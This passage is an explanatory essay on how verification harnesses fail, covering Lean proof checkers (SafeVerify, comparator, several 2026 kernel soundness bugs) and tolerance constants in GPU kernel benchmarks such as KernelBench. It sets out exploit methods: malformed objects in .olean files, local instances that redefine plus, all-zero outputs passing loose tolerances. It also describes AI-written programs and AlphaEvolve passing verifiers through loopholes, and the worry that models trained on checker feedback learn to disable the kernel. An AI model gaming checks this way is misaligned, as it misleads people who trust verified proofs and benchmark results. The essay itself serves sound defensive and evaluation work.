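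SafeVerify, a tool that GasStationManager maintains, does have such a list. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, it takes two saved files. The target file contains the statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and the submission should supply those proofs. SafeVerify replays both files through the kernel, then checks that each declaration in the target has a match in the submission with the same name, kind and type. It allows only the three standard axioms. If the theorem is missing, SafeVerify reports "declaration not found in submission".

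GasStationManager also keeps a version of the tool for Lean 4.9.0, which can check DeepSeek-Prover-V2's miniF2F solutions, and versions for Kimina Prover and other systems.

The three tests give nearly the same result for the `apply?` bug. The bug was in the elaborator's error handling, whose role was to carry a message from the proof attempt to the software that recorded a success, and the message was lost. Lean's developers fixed the bug, but any benchmark that looked up the theorem by name would have been safe without the fix. The failure belongs to the harness if the harness includes the part of Lean that reports errors.

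### A malformed number

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presents a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that did reach the kernel. The file contains code that disguises a negative number as a natural number and sends the kernel a definition containing it. No ordinary Lean definition could produce such an object. The kernel compares natural numbers with fast built-in routines, which gave contradictory results when comparing this object with a fixed bound. Given that contradiction, the rest of the proof took one line. `#print axioms` listed only the standard axiom `propext`.

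The proof passed `lean4checker` and SafeVerify, which both load the `.olean` file. That file preserves the malformed object as the attacker built it. `comparator` instead exports the proof as text and reads it back before the kernel checks it. The export turned the object into the ordinary number 4,294,967,296, and the kernel rejected the proof.

When Rute asked whether the proof was valid, Hanson compared it to MissingNo, a glitch in the early Pokémon games that behaves like a Pokémon. Hanson thought someone could in principle have used the exploit to claim rewards on TheoremMarketplace, a website that pays for proofs automatically and relies on SafeVerify. Vadim Fomin, its developer, replied that the site was still running on play money because he had not been confident it was robust.

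Less than six hours after Hanson's post, GasStationManager changed SafeVerify to block the example. The tool had always been meant to reject definitions that Lean marks as unsafe, but it checked for them after the replay, which skips them. It now checks before the replay.

### Whose fault was it?

According to GasStationManager, either the kernel's acceptance of such a proof is a bug that Lean's developers need to fix, or malformed objects are beyond the kernel's responsibility. He leaned towards the first answer, at least for this example. He argued that if the kernel handles natural numbers natively, its developers should make that code robust or leave such calculations to the compiler.

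Böving defended the second answer. He thought the natural numbers were a distraction from the way Lean loads `.olean` files. Lean maps the contents of the file straight into memory and follows the pointers it finds there without validating them, so an attacker who controls the file can place arbitrary data where the kernel will read it. Böving suspected that other attacks of this kind were possible, for example by giving an expression a false hash code, a short number that the kernel uses to compare expressions quickly. Because the kernel cannot guard every pointer it follows, he saw refusing to load `.olean` files from untrusted authors as the only consistent defence. He expected Rocq's kernel to have the same weakness.

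GasStationManager then asked how to tell a well-formed object from a malformed one. Böving answered that an object is well formed if it is built with the constructors of the safe part of Lean, which are the official ways of making an expression. The kernel assumes that every object it receives is well formed. He described everyday Lean as a fast path that cuts corners and is meant for well-intentioned users. Hanson added that checking every object on arrival might slow the kernel down.

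Böving has the better case on defence, because GasStationManager's repair stops definitions marked as unsafe, but SafeVerify still loads files that an attacker may have crafted in some other way. But if the kernel is responsible only for well-formed input, as Böving argues, then the kernel's acceptance of a proof means little unless something else guarantees that the input is well-formed. Neither `lean4checker` nor SafeVerify guaranteed this.

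The three tests reflect the disagreement over where the fault was. The test of role points to the checker, because the kernel's role is to decide whether a proof is valid and it gave the wrong answer. The test of repair points to the harness, because SafeVerify's developer made the change and `comparator` needed none. The test of location has no agreed answer, because GasStationManager placed the fault in the kernel's arithmetic and Böving placed it in any software that gives the kernel unvalidated memory.

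### The same text with a different meaning

An attacker can also leave the kernel alone and change what the theorem means. The statement of `even_add`, the theorem about the sum of two even numbers, contains a plus sign, which has no single fixed meaning in Lean. Lean looks up a type-class instance, a declaration that specifies which operation a symbol stands for between values of a given type. A file can declare its own instance, so a line above the theorem could make plus on natural numbers always return 0. The text of `even_add` would be unchanged, but its conclusion would now be that 0 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2.

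The kernel then receives a correct proof of this trivial statement and accepts it. `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual, and `lean4checker` confirms that the proof is valid. A harness that searches the file for the theorem's original text finds an exact match. Rute listed this use of local instances among the known exploits, along with code that changes how Lean reads its keywords.

Comparing the statements after elaboration is the only way to detect the change, because the core language specifies the exact operation behind each symbol. SafeVerify and `comparator` both make this comparison.

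Here the tests give more sharply conflicting results than for the `apply?` bug. The specification includes every definition that the statement relies on, so the new instance became part of it and, by the test of role, the exploit belongs to the specification. But the benchmark's statement was correct as written. The submission passed because the harness compared the statements as text, and the people who run the harness would fix this by comparing the elaborated statements.

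| Failure | Location | Role | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The `apply?` bug | Error handling in Lean's elaborator | Carries the verdict | Lean's developers, or a harness that looks for the theorem |
| The malformed number | Disputed between the kernel and the software that loads its input | Decides | SafeVerify's developer |
| The altered plus sign | The harness's comparison of texts | Sets what counts | The people who run the harness |

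### How comparator works

`comparator` blocks all three failures. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, built it for a series of competitions in which AI systems solve olympiad problems. In Rute's thread, Böving explained its basic idea as trusting one file completely and assuming that the other may be "arbitrarily evil". The current procedure, as Reservoir's *Comparator* sets it out, has these main steps:

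1. **Trusted statement.** The user writes a challenge file with the theorem's statement and `sorry` in place of a proof, and lists the permitted axioms. Lean compiles this file separately, so an instance declared in the solution cannot change its meaning.
2. **Sandboxed build.** Lean compiles the solution in a sandbox. Code in the solution can still run, but it cannot reach the network, and it can write only to the project's build directory and the system's device files. This protects the computer and the challenge file from tampering.
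3. **Export.** A separate sandboxed process turns the compiled solution into text. `comparator` reads the text and constructs fresh expressions from it, which is how it removed Hanson's malformed number. An attacker who took control of the export process could still only send `comparator` more text.
4. **Comparison.** `comparator` looks for each named theorem in the exported solution and compares its statement with the one in the challenge, including every definition underneath. This step catches the altered plus sign. It also catches the `apply?` bug, because a theorem that Lean dropped is not in the export.
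5. **Axioms.** `comparator` rejects a proof that uses any axiom outside the permitted list, including those of `native_decide` unless the user has allowed them.
6. **Replay.** Lean's kernel checks the exported proof from the beginning, and the user can add a second check with nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. The replay catches theorems that code in the solution slipped into the environment unchecked, as well as solutions that simply switched the kernel off with a debugging option.

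Lean's kernel runs the final replay in the same process as `comparator`. The developers consider this safe because no code from the solution runs there. The worst remaining outcome is that the kernel accepts a proof it should reject, and using a separate process would not prevent that.

The early design had a gap involving the prelude, the core library that every Lean file normally starts from. The kernel treats some declarations in the prelude specially. Joseph Myers asked in Rute's thread about a solution that brings its own, hostile prelude. Böving replied that `comparator` would detect a change to anything the challenge used, but a solution could in principle alter a part that the challenge did not mention. According to Reservoir's current description, the comparison always includes the declarations that the kernel treats specially.

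The comparison can also reject some honest work. Myers pointed out that when a file has different imports, Lean may find the same operation by a different route. The two statements are then equal under Lean's rules but written differently in the core language. Böving confirmed that `comparator` requires them to be written identically.

Speed is a larger obstacle. Böving timed the tool on a recent proof of an Erdős problem, and it took 20 seconds on one processor core, including a fresh check of mathlib. He thought reinforcement learning would need an answer within about a second. Jannis Limperg explained that the delay wastes computing capacity because the graphics processors that train the model sit idle while the checker works. Rute noted that only proofs that compile need the full check, which lowers the average checking time, but still thought 20 seconds was too slow for many training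 runs.

A faster version of `comparator` could treat mathlib's theorems as permitted axioms and skip their proofs. Böving described how to do this but did not want it in the official tool, because he wanted "passed `comparator`" to mean only one thing. Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name. Rute warned that without a fast and reliable check, developers will train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's front end and may not notice. For instance, a model given feedback that its proof passed the tactics but failed the kernel might learn to disable the kernel.

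### Two kernel bugs six days apart

`comparator` prevents proofs from bypassing the kernel, so the main remaining risk on this path is the kernel itself, along with assumptions about the sandbox and the machine. In July 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for two soundness bugs in the kernel.

Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It concerned opaque declarations, whose contents the kernel checks once and then never unfolds. The kernel did not check these contents for loose variables, meaning variables that nothing in the expression introduces, although it already did so for ordinary definitions and theorems. According to *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's notes for the 22 July release, a hostile program could use the gap to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already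 has "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted, so the developers concluded that the bug allowed no new attacks. The bug did not affect `comparator`.

The second bug came to light through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of "False", the proposition that should have no proof, and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, recounted these events in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

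The fault was in how the kernel handles inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to construct their members. For example, a tree can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This type is "nested" because trees appear inside another type, the list. The kernel deals with nesting by generating an auxiliary type, here a special-purpose type for lists of trees.

Some types have a phantom parameter, an input that none of their constructors mention. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped phantom parameters and the expressions the user had supplied for them. The kernel therefore never checked those expressions, and a prover could supply an ill-typed one and use it to derive a contradiction. Lean's front end does check them, so an attacker had to write code that sends the declaration to the kernel directly.

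That code runs while Lean compiles the file, but the declaration it creates contains only legitimate parts. The declaration survives export as text, and the kernel accepts it in a clean process where no hostile code is running. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore warns that an attacker can exploit this bug "even when using comparator".

A version of nanoda, a second kernel, that was only a week old also accepted Kumar's false proof, because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda checks the expressions that Lean's kernel overlooked, so it should have caught the proof, but this version did not verify the type name in a projection, an expression that takes one field out of a structure. The proof's hidden expression was a faulty projection, which Lean's kernel never checked and the older nanoda checked without detecting the fault. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug independently,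 and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report.

According to the postmortem, Kumar believes the two bugs surfaced together by coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, suggested that both surfaced then because models had recently become strong enough to find them. The next month's discoveries fit Breitner's suggestion but do not rule out that the model had seen the report.

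*CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, NIST's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes both omissions to Lean's kernel in a description by the security company VulnCheck. But De Moura places only the missing check on nested types in Lean's kernel, and the projection fault in nanoda. Lean's developers added a check on projection names in August, but they described it as hardening rather than a fix for a soundness bug.

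NIST also says in its entry that exploitation requires running a program inside the Lean process. That is true of creating the false proof, but a reader could wrongly conclude that checking the proof in a separate process was enough. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every Lean version before 4.32.2 as affected and rates the severity medium. Such ratings describe the danger to a computer, but for someone who relies on a proof, few faults are worse than a false theorem proved with no extra axioms.

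### When the answer depends on how the kernel is called

The three tests give the same result for both July bugs. Both were in the kernel's source code, both affected the part that decides, and Lean's developers fixed both by changing the kernel. But users of `comparator` were exposed to only one of them.

The two bugs mattered less to users with weaker harnesses. If a benchmark merely compiles each submission and records a success when Lean reports no errors, hostile code in the submission runs beside the kernel and can bypass it altogether, so neither bug gave an attacker much new ability. For a user of `comparator`, however, the Collatz bug made an otherwise reliable verdict worthless. Kernel bugs matter more as the harness improves because attackers have fewer easy alternatives.

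Lean's developers now describe kernel bugs in these terms. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (10 August 2026) says whether each kernel fix that bears on soundness affected users of `comparator`. It lists five soundness problems, including the two from July, plus one "possible" case. Two of the five affected `comparator`: the Collatz bug and an error in recognising which types are propositions.

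This usage does not quite match Böving's position in January. He wanted `comparator` to be a judge that people could trick only by finding a bug in the kernel "when its invariants are upheld", meaning when every object the kernel receives is well formed. Hanson's number broke that condition, so by his definition it did not reveal a kernel bug. Loose variables do not break it in the same way, because they are a legitimate part of Lean's expression language, which tactics use while constructing a proof. The kernel should have rejected them in a finished declaration, and the developers called its failure to do so a soundness bug even though `comparator` was safe.

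"A bug in the checker" can mean that the kernel's code departs from the rules of Lean's logic on input it is supposed to handle, as in both July bugs, or that a false proof would pass the check a particular user runs. The second meaning covers the Collatz bug for users of `comparator` and Hanson's number for users of SafeVerify in early January, whether or not the kernel was responsible. Developers need the first meaning to know what to repair, while someone deciding whether to believe a theorem needs the second, and also needs to know which harness called the kernel.

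*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, uses the second meaning in a public bet about Lean. It bets that within a year an AI-generated proof would pass `comparator` and attract the attention of experienced Lean users, who would need at least 48 hours to discover that it was flawed. Either a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean would count.

### Checking with several kernels

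De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations. He also pointed out that this holds only for users who keep both programs up to date. How much a second kernel helps depends on how different it is from the first. For example, lean4lean, the version of the kernel written in Lean, also had the Collatz bug, because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code.

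Less than a month later, two kernels accepted the same false proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), from 21 August, describes an error in the test that decides whether an expression is a proposition. When the kernel could not simplify the expression's type far enough to decide, it treated the expression as not a proposition instead of reporting an error. It therefore skipped a safeguard that stops users from extracting data from a proof, which allowed an attacker to derive a contradiction. nanoda, which Bailey had written independently, also accepted the false proof. Lean's developers believed that lean4lean did not have this bug.

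A second kernel, nanoda, rejected both exploits written for another fault in the same release. To save time, Lean's kernel cached which expressions it had found equal and merged them into groups. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal too. But its equality test is incomplete, so it sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions. The kernel could therefore return "no" when comparing A and C directly and "yes" when comparing them later. With a carefully arranged input, this change of answer made it possible to build a type whose rules contradicted each other. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the fault with the company's internal models and reported it, and an OpenAI agent then wrote the two exploits.

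These cases show that two kernels can share an error even when different people wrote them. They do not show how often this happens, since people and models were searching for bugs and nobody counted the failed attempts. More variety among checkers would help, and it now exists. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, has more than a dozen entries, though some are variants of the same program. Most are written in Rust, but others are in Lean and even assembly language. Another approach is to prove a checker correct. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly for this purpose and has verified parts of it.

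Both approaches were used in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several checkers on an inert export, which malicious code in the source files could not affect. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

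*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, adds details from mathematician Andrew Sutherland's log. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, several independent checkers accepted the full export, and two comparison tools confirmed that the five main theorems matched their intended statements. On 22 November the official kernel was still replaying the export. It had already checked each module during compilation, but in the same process as any code the module contained. The independent checkers' results were therefore the stronger evidence at that point for a reader worried about malicious code.

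## Tolerance constants: a specification kept in test code

Unlike the kernel of a proof assistant, which never accepts two expressions as nearly equal, tests of optimized GPU programs routinely accept nearly equal results, because two correct programs can round differently. Two constants usually set how much difference is acceptable, and developers keep them in test code, separate from the task description.

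### The comparison rule

If y is a number in the new program's output and r is the matching number in the reference output, the new program passes when

|y − r| ≤ atol + rtol · |r|

for every element. The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance. The relative tolerance, rtol, adds an allowance in proportion to the reference value. With both set to 0.01, as in the original KernelBench, a reference value of 100 allows an error of 1.01 and a reference value of 0.5 allows 0.015. The absolute part is necessary because the relative part vanishes when r is 0, and then even a harmless rounding error would fail.

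The size of a rounding error depends on the number format. A single rounding normally causes a relative error of at most about 0.00000006 in fp32, a 32-bit format, 0.0005 in fp16 and 0.004 in bf16 (Shi 2026, *Beyond atol and rtol*). Fp16 and bf16 are 16-bit formats, which use less memory and allow faster calculation.

The order of operations also affects the result. In fp32, (1,000,000 − 1,000,000) + 0.1 gives 0.1, but (1,000,000 + 0.1) − 1,000,000 gives 0.125, because the format has no number closer to 1,000,000.1 than 1,000,000.125. A GPU program divides a long sum among thousands of threads, so it rarely adds the numbers in the same order as the reference.

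The constants belong to all three layers, since they are in the harness's source code, the checker applies them, and they determine which outputs count as correct, which is the role of a specification. The PyTorch reference defines the function to compute but not how closely a program must match it. If the reference gives 0.1, whether 0.125 is acceptable depends on the constants. Under KernelBench's original constants it is not, because the error is 0.025 and the allowance is 0.011.

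### Zeros that pass as a softmax

Softmax is an operation that turns a list of n scores into probabilities:

softmax(x)<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>x<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>x<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>x<sub>n</sub></sup>)

The outputs are positive and add up to 1, so their average is exactly 1/n. With 16,384 classes, the average is about 0.000061.

Suppose the scores are similar, so that every output is close to this average, and both tolerances are 0.001. A program that returns only zeros makes an error of about 0.000061 on each element. The allowance is just over 0.001, about 16 times the error, so the zeros pass. In general, zeros pass whenever every reference value is at most atol / (1 − rtol). They would fail if one class had a probability of 0.9, for example, but random test inputs often don't produce a probability that high. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the largest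 output is only about 1.6 times the average.

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), a start-up's account of its own AI agent, describes how a wrong softmax passed the test for a KernelBench problem. The agent combined a matrix multiplication, a dropout step and a softmax over 16,384 classes in one program for an AMD chip. The program requested 256 bytes more fast on-chip memory than the chip allows. An older version of AMD's software ignored the excess, and the program returned meaningless numbers after 0.02 milliseconds. The test accepted them at tolerances of 0.001 and recorded a speedup of 104.89x.

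Wafer's engineers noticed only because the speed was implausible. They added a check that repeated runs give identical outputs. It catches this program because the contents of the stray memory change between runs, but it would not catch a program that always returned zeros.

In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) tested the first 60 of KernelBench's single-operation problems. By then the benchmark used tolerances of 0.0001 for fp32 and 0.01 for the 16-bit formats. An output of all zeros passed on four of the 60 problems at the 16-bit tolerance and on two at the fp32 tolerance. The softmax problem had 393,216 numbers in each row, so the values in a correct output averaged 0.0000025, about one four-thousandth of the 16-bit tolerance.

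Two AI-written programs in the researchers' own results had passed this way. One applied softmax separately to each block of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The researchers treated it as their best result for two days. Its typical output was near 0.001, which is 384 times too large but still below 0.01. The fp32 setting would have caught it. The other program filled in only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283x speedup. Even the fp32 setting would probably have accepted it. Both programs came from ordinary sampling, without any training that rewarded speed.

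### Constants that would catch the zeros

We can use the comparison rule to work out which constants reject an all-zero output when the correct outputs are nearly uniform. The table uses the PyTorch defaults listed in a blog post by drisspg (2025), who explains that they are meant to cover only rounding error.

| atol and rtol | Where the setting comes from | Zeros for 16,384 classes | Zeros for 393,216 classes |
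|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | KernelBench's original test | Pass | Pass |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | Wafer's test | Pass | Pass |
| 0.0001 and 0.0001 | KernelBench's later fp32 test | Pass | Pass |
| 0.00001 and 0.0000013 | PyTorch's default for fp32 | Fail | Pass |
| 0.000001 and 0.001 | Hypothetical | Fail | Fail |

A test for softmax alone could use the last row, because a correct fp32 program's error is far smaller than the output. But a harness usually applies the same constants to every problem. When 1,000,000, 0.1 and −1,000,000 are summed in fp32, two orders of addition can differ by 0.025. PyTorch's default tolerance is about 0.00001 for this sum, so it would reject a correct program that used one order if the reference used the other.

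Real programs also fail at strict tolerances. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored programs written by seven AI models at tolerances of 0.001 and 0.0001. On single-operation problems, the stricter tolerance cut the share that GPT-5.5 solved from 99% to 83%. Gemini 3 Flash lost 25 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost none. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to ordinary rounding error in long sums. They estimate a relative error of about 0.00012 for a sum of a million terms, and up to 0.0006 after several successive operations. Their value for the fp32 rounding unit is twice the correct one, but their argument still holds because half of the upper estimate, 0.0003, exceeds the 0.0001 tolerance.

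Their explanation fits some operations better than others. They list softmax among the operations whose rounding error approaches 0.0001, but every correct output of the very wide softmax is far smaller than that. They also do not report how many of the programs rejected only under the stricter setting were honest and how many were faulty.

The tolerance also affects the speed score, because the benchmark averages speed only over correct programs. Under the stricter setting, GPT-5.5's average speedup on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25, although its programs were the same. Many of the problems that dropped out involved long sums, on which its programs were slower than PyTorch.

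Shi found that PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of runs of correct programs from Liger-Kernel, a library of GPU programs for training language models. Often the reference was less accurate than the program being tested. In one bf16 calculation, the true value was about 0.0014649. The library's program returned 0.0014648, and the PyTorch reference returned 0.0018158. The two results differed by about nine times the allowance, so the test rejected the library's result even though it was more accurate.

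There is not always a good value in between. *MKEvolve* (2026) reports that for an attention block, a standard component of language models, an absolute tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct output, while 0.01 missed two of five planted bugs. The right tolerance can also change with the input to a single program. Shi found that the smallest tolerance that accepted every correct version of one bf16 normalization was 0.00625 for ordinary random inputs and 0.125 for nearly degenerate rows, a 20-fold difference.

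One alternative is to measure the error relative to the size of the whole output. Agarwal and colleagues require this relative error, ‖y − r‖ / ‖r‖, to stay below 0.02. An all-zero output always fails because its relative error is 1, whatever the number of classes. Shi instead calculates a separate tolerance for each output from the input and the steps of the computation. On one GPU, Shi's tool caught 116 of 124 planted faults that changed the result, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and it rejected no correct run in the main tests. Shi was testing her own tool, and the results depend on assumptions about how the hardware rounds, but the comparison also included 400 tuned settings of atol and rtol. Among the settings that rejected at most 1% of correct runs for every kind of input, the best caught 31 of 53 faults, while Shi's tool caught 50.

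Tolerances tend to grow. Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source libraries and estimated that developers loosened a test about 2.5 times as often as they tightened one. One test in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, set both tolerance constants to 0.5 while the code under test was reading from the wrong place in memory. The developers tightened the constants to between 0.005 and 0.01 when they fixed the bug. A developer who loosens a constant to stop a false alarm also changes what the test counts as correct, perhaps without thinking of it as a change to the specification.

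### How KernelBench's developers revised the test

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab deliberately set KernelBench's original tolerance at 0.01, as "a generous threshold enabling precision changes and alternative algorithms". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later re-evaluated the benchmark and removed 43 tasks. According to *KernelBench v0.1*, the lab's announcement of a revised version, METR's criteria for removal included outputs lost in the noise at the 0.01 level, outputs that barely changed with the random seed, and calculations that always reduce to a constant, such as the mean of a softmax.

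The developers changed the problems so that outputs would "remain inside the dynamic range that our tolerances assume". The announcement gives no new tolerances. They corrected tasks that multiplied inputs by numbers small enough to push the outputs towards zero, reordered operations that had cancelled each other out, and replaced two single-operation tasks. They also added an optional tool that draws test inputs from a mixture of distributions, but the normal distribution remained the default.

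The developers also enlarged dozens of problems to run for between 1 and 15 milliseconds, which could work against this aim. These problems had finished within microseconds on an H100, an Nvidia GPU, so launching a program took far longer than the calculation. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Enlarging a problem like ReLU doesn't change the magnitude of its outputs, but a softmax over more classes has smaller outputs, so more wrong answers fit within a fixed tolerance.

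Zhang and colleagues also found three problems, missed in the revision, whose correct output is always zero. One normalizes groups of numbers to have a mean of zero and then takes their mean. GPT-5.5 recognized all three and returned zeros, with speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Unlike the zeros for softmax, these are mathematically correct, so no tolerance could reject them. The fault is in the specification alone, and Zhang and colleagues excluded the problems.

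*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) compares KernelBench's test with a stricter verifier on 2,638 programs. KernelBench's test accepted 2,472 of them, but the stricter verifier rejected 1,487 of those. Tightening the fp32 constant in KernelBench's test from 0.01 to 0.0001 only reduced that number to 1,263. The paper describes all 1,487 programs as broken. Of these, 958 failed at least one check that involves no tolerance, but calling the other 529 broken depends on accepting the verifier's own numerical standard.

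For the zero-valued softmax, the location test points to the harness, where the constant is, and the role test points to the specification. The repair test points to no single layer, because developers can reduce the constant in the harness, change the problem's size or inputs in the specification, or replace the comparison in the checker. KernelBench's developers have used the first two repairs, and Agarwal and colleagues propose the third.

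### Lower precision as an optimization or an exploit

Suppose a task supplies fp32 inputs and the reference calculates in fp32. A submitted program converts the inputs to bf16, multiplies them on the GPU's tensor cores, which are circuits for fast matrix multiplication, and returns the result in fp32. Each conversion to bf16 changes a number by at most about 0.4%, and some of the errors cancel in a long sum, so many such programs will stay within a tolerance of 1%.

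This can reasonably be called an optimization, because the program does the whole calculation on the real inputs and engineers make the same trade when they run neural networks. Zhang and colleagues describe TF32, a mode that shortens fp32 numbers before multiplying them. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, and it makes some matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast with little loss of accuracy for neural networks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence set its tolerance with precision changes in mind. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes GPU programs, reports that the benchmark it used also permits lower precision if the data types match and the outputs stay within tolerance.

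The case against silently lowering precision is that the user asked for an fp32 calculation and received a less accurate one. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) treats silent reductions in precision alongside reward hacking, and judges them by their effect on the accuracy of the complete AI model. A program may also be faster only because it uses a lower-precision format that the reference could have used too. When Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 in the reference, GPT-5.5's average speedup on problems that combine several operations fell from 1.67 to 0.88. Programs could still use lower precision after this change, but they no longer earned a speedup for TF32 alone.

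The comparison rule cannot settle the dispute, because its only inputs are y, r and the two constants. If two programs both return 1.003 where the reference returns 1, the test must give them the same verdict, even if one is off because it added the numbers in a different order and the other because it rounded them to bf16. Accepting the first and rejecting the second requires a rule about how a program may calculate, and tightening the constants doesn't supply one.

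Zhang and colleagues left the same gap when they asked two AI models to review the code of fast programs. They told the reviewers to consider whether conversions between formats "preserve the required numerical precision" but did not state what precision was required, so each reviewer had to decide.

*CompoundingKernel* adopted a stricter written rule than its benchmark's. A program that calculates at reduced precision must keep the declared input and output types and pass a robustness check that repeats the test with 16 random seeds. The rule permits methods that emulate fp32 on faster circuits, which it distinguishes from plain bf16 or fp16 arithmetic. These methods split each number into several shorter ones and combine the products, recovering most of the lost digits.

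Shi formalizes the missing rule as a precision plan, which accompanies the reference program. The plan specifies the format of every stored intermediate result, the format in which each sum accumulates, and the required accuracy of functions such as the exponential. It does not specify the order of addition. A program that rounds anywhere the plan does not allow is incorrect by definition. The bf16 program is therefore correct under a plan that calls for bf16 multiplication and incorrect under one that calls for fp32, even if its outputs are identical in both cases.

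A program can also break a rule by being too accurate. Liger-Kernel's developers changed one program that had been more accurate than the version in Hugging Face's library. Shi's tool accepts the older program when the standard is the intended mathematics. If the standard is to reproduce the Hugging Face version's rounding, the older program violates it, but the tool's bounds are too wide to detect the violation. So a written plan makes it possible to say whether a program is correct, but a numerical test may still be unable to check it.

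On the original KernelBench, the bf16 program is an optimization, because the benchmark's developers had announced they meant to allow precision changes. On a benchmark that requires fp32 arithmetic, the same program would be an exploit if it passed. If the developers have given only two tolerance constants, there is no settled answer as to whether the program is an optimization or an exploit.

### Benchmarks that state the precision

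High-Performance Linpack, the benchmark behind the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, has had a rule of this kind for a long time. The task is to solve a system of n linear equations, Ax = b. A solution passes if

‖Ax − b‖ / (ε · (‖A‖ · ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) · n)

is below a fixed threshold, normally 16. Here ‖ ‖ measures the size of a vector or matrix, and ε is the rounding unit of 64-bit arithmetic. Because the formula takes the size of the problem's numbers into account, an answer of all zeros cannot pass. It gives 1/(εn), which is about nine billion for a million equations.

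The TOP500 rules also require 64-bit arithmetic. They exclude programs that solve the equations at lower precision and then refine the answer, even if the refined answer would meet the residual threshold. Those programs have a separate benchmark, HPL-MxP. Because the rules restrict the method as well as the accuracy of the answer, a competitor can look up whether a low-precision method is allowed.

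GPU benchmarks are harder to regulate this way because they cover many operations. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programs for AI accelerators, sets an accuracy standard for each number format and by default calculates its reference in 64-bit arithmetic. It acknowledges that a single bound for each format cannot suit every operation, since errors build up differently in each, and plans to move to Huawei's commercial precision standard.

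*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) derives part of its tolerance from the problem. For most formats, it raises the absolute tolerance to at least

ε · √ℓ · max|r|

where ε is the rounding unit of the format used for sums and ℓ is roughly the number of terms in each sum. For an fp32 matrix multiplication with 4,096 terms per sum, this comes to about 0.000008 times the largest output. If ε√ℓ is as large as the relative tolerance, the benchmark usually declares the case "ungradeable" instead of marking the program wrong. The formula can only raise the tolerance, so it protects honest programs but would not reject an all-zero softmax if the starting value were too large. When the developers corrupted correct outputs in 17 ways, the tolerance accepted at most 2.1% of the wrong outputs in one setting and 7.0% in another. A further check on the output as a whole lowered the second figure to 3.2%.

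### Slack in checks of mathematical constructions

Tolerances cause similar trouble in mathematics when a computer searches for an object with certain properties and a numerical program checks the result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 67 problems of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score well. The researchers observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the verifier instead of solutions. Some loopholes arose because the verifier checked a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, at only a finite set of points.

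Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, described a clear case in *math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025), in which the task was to find a polygon where every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The verifier treated two distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the points in almost the same location. As with the softmax, the quantities that matter are smaller than the tolerance. If four points lie within a trillionth of one another, their distances to any fifth point differ by at most a trillionth, and a verifier with a larger tolerance treats those distances as equal.

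Tao recommends exact or interval arithmetic instead of floating-point numbers. Interval arithmetic represents each number by lower and upper bounds that are certain to contain it. A verifier can then prove that one distance is greater than another if their intervals do not overlap. Intervals alone cannot generally prove that two distances are equal, so the polygon problem needs exact arithmetic or a separate mathematical argument.

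For problems involving continuous motion, the researchers scored solutions conservatively. The moving sofa problem, for example, asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the motion only at a finite number of moments, so a shape could have passed through a wall between those moments. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the motion. Under this rule, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best possible sofa.

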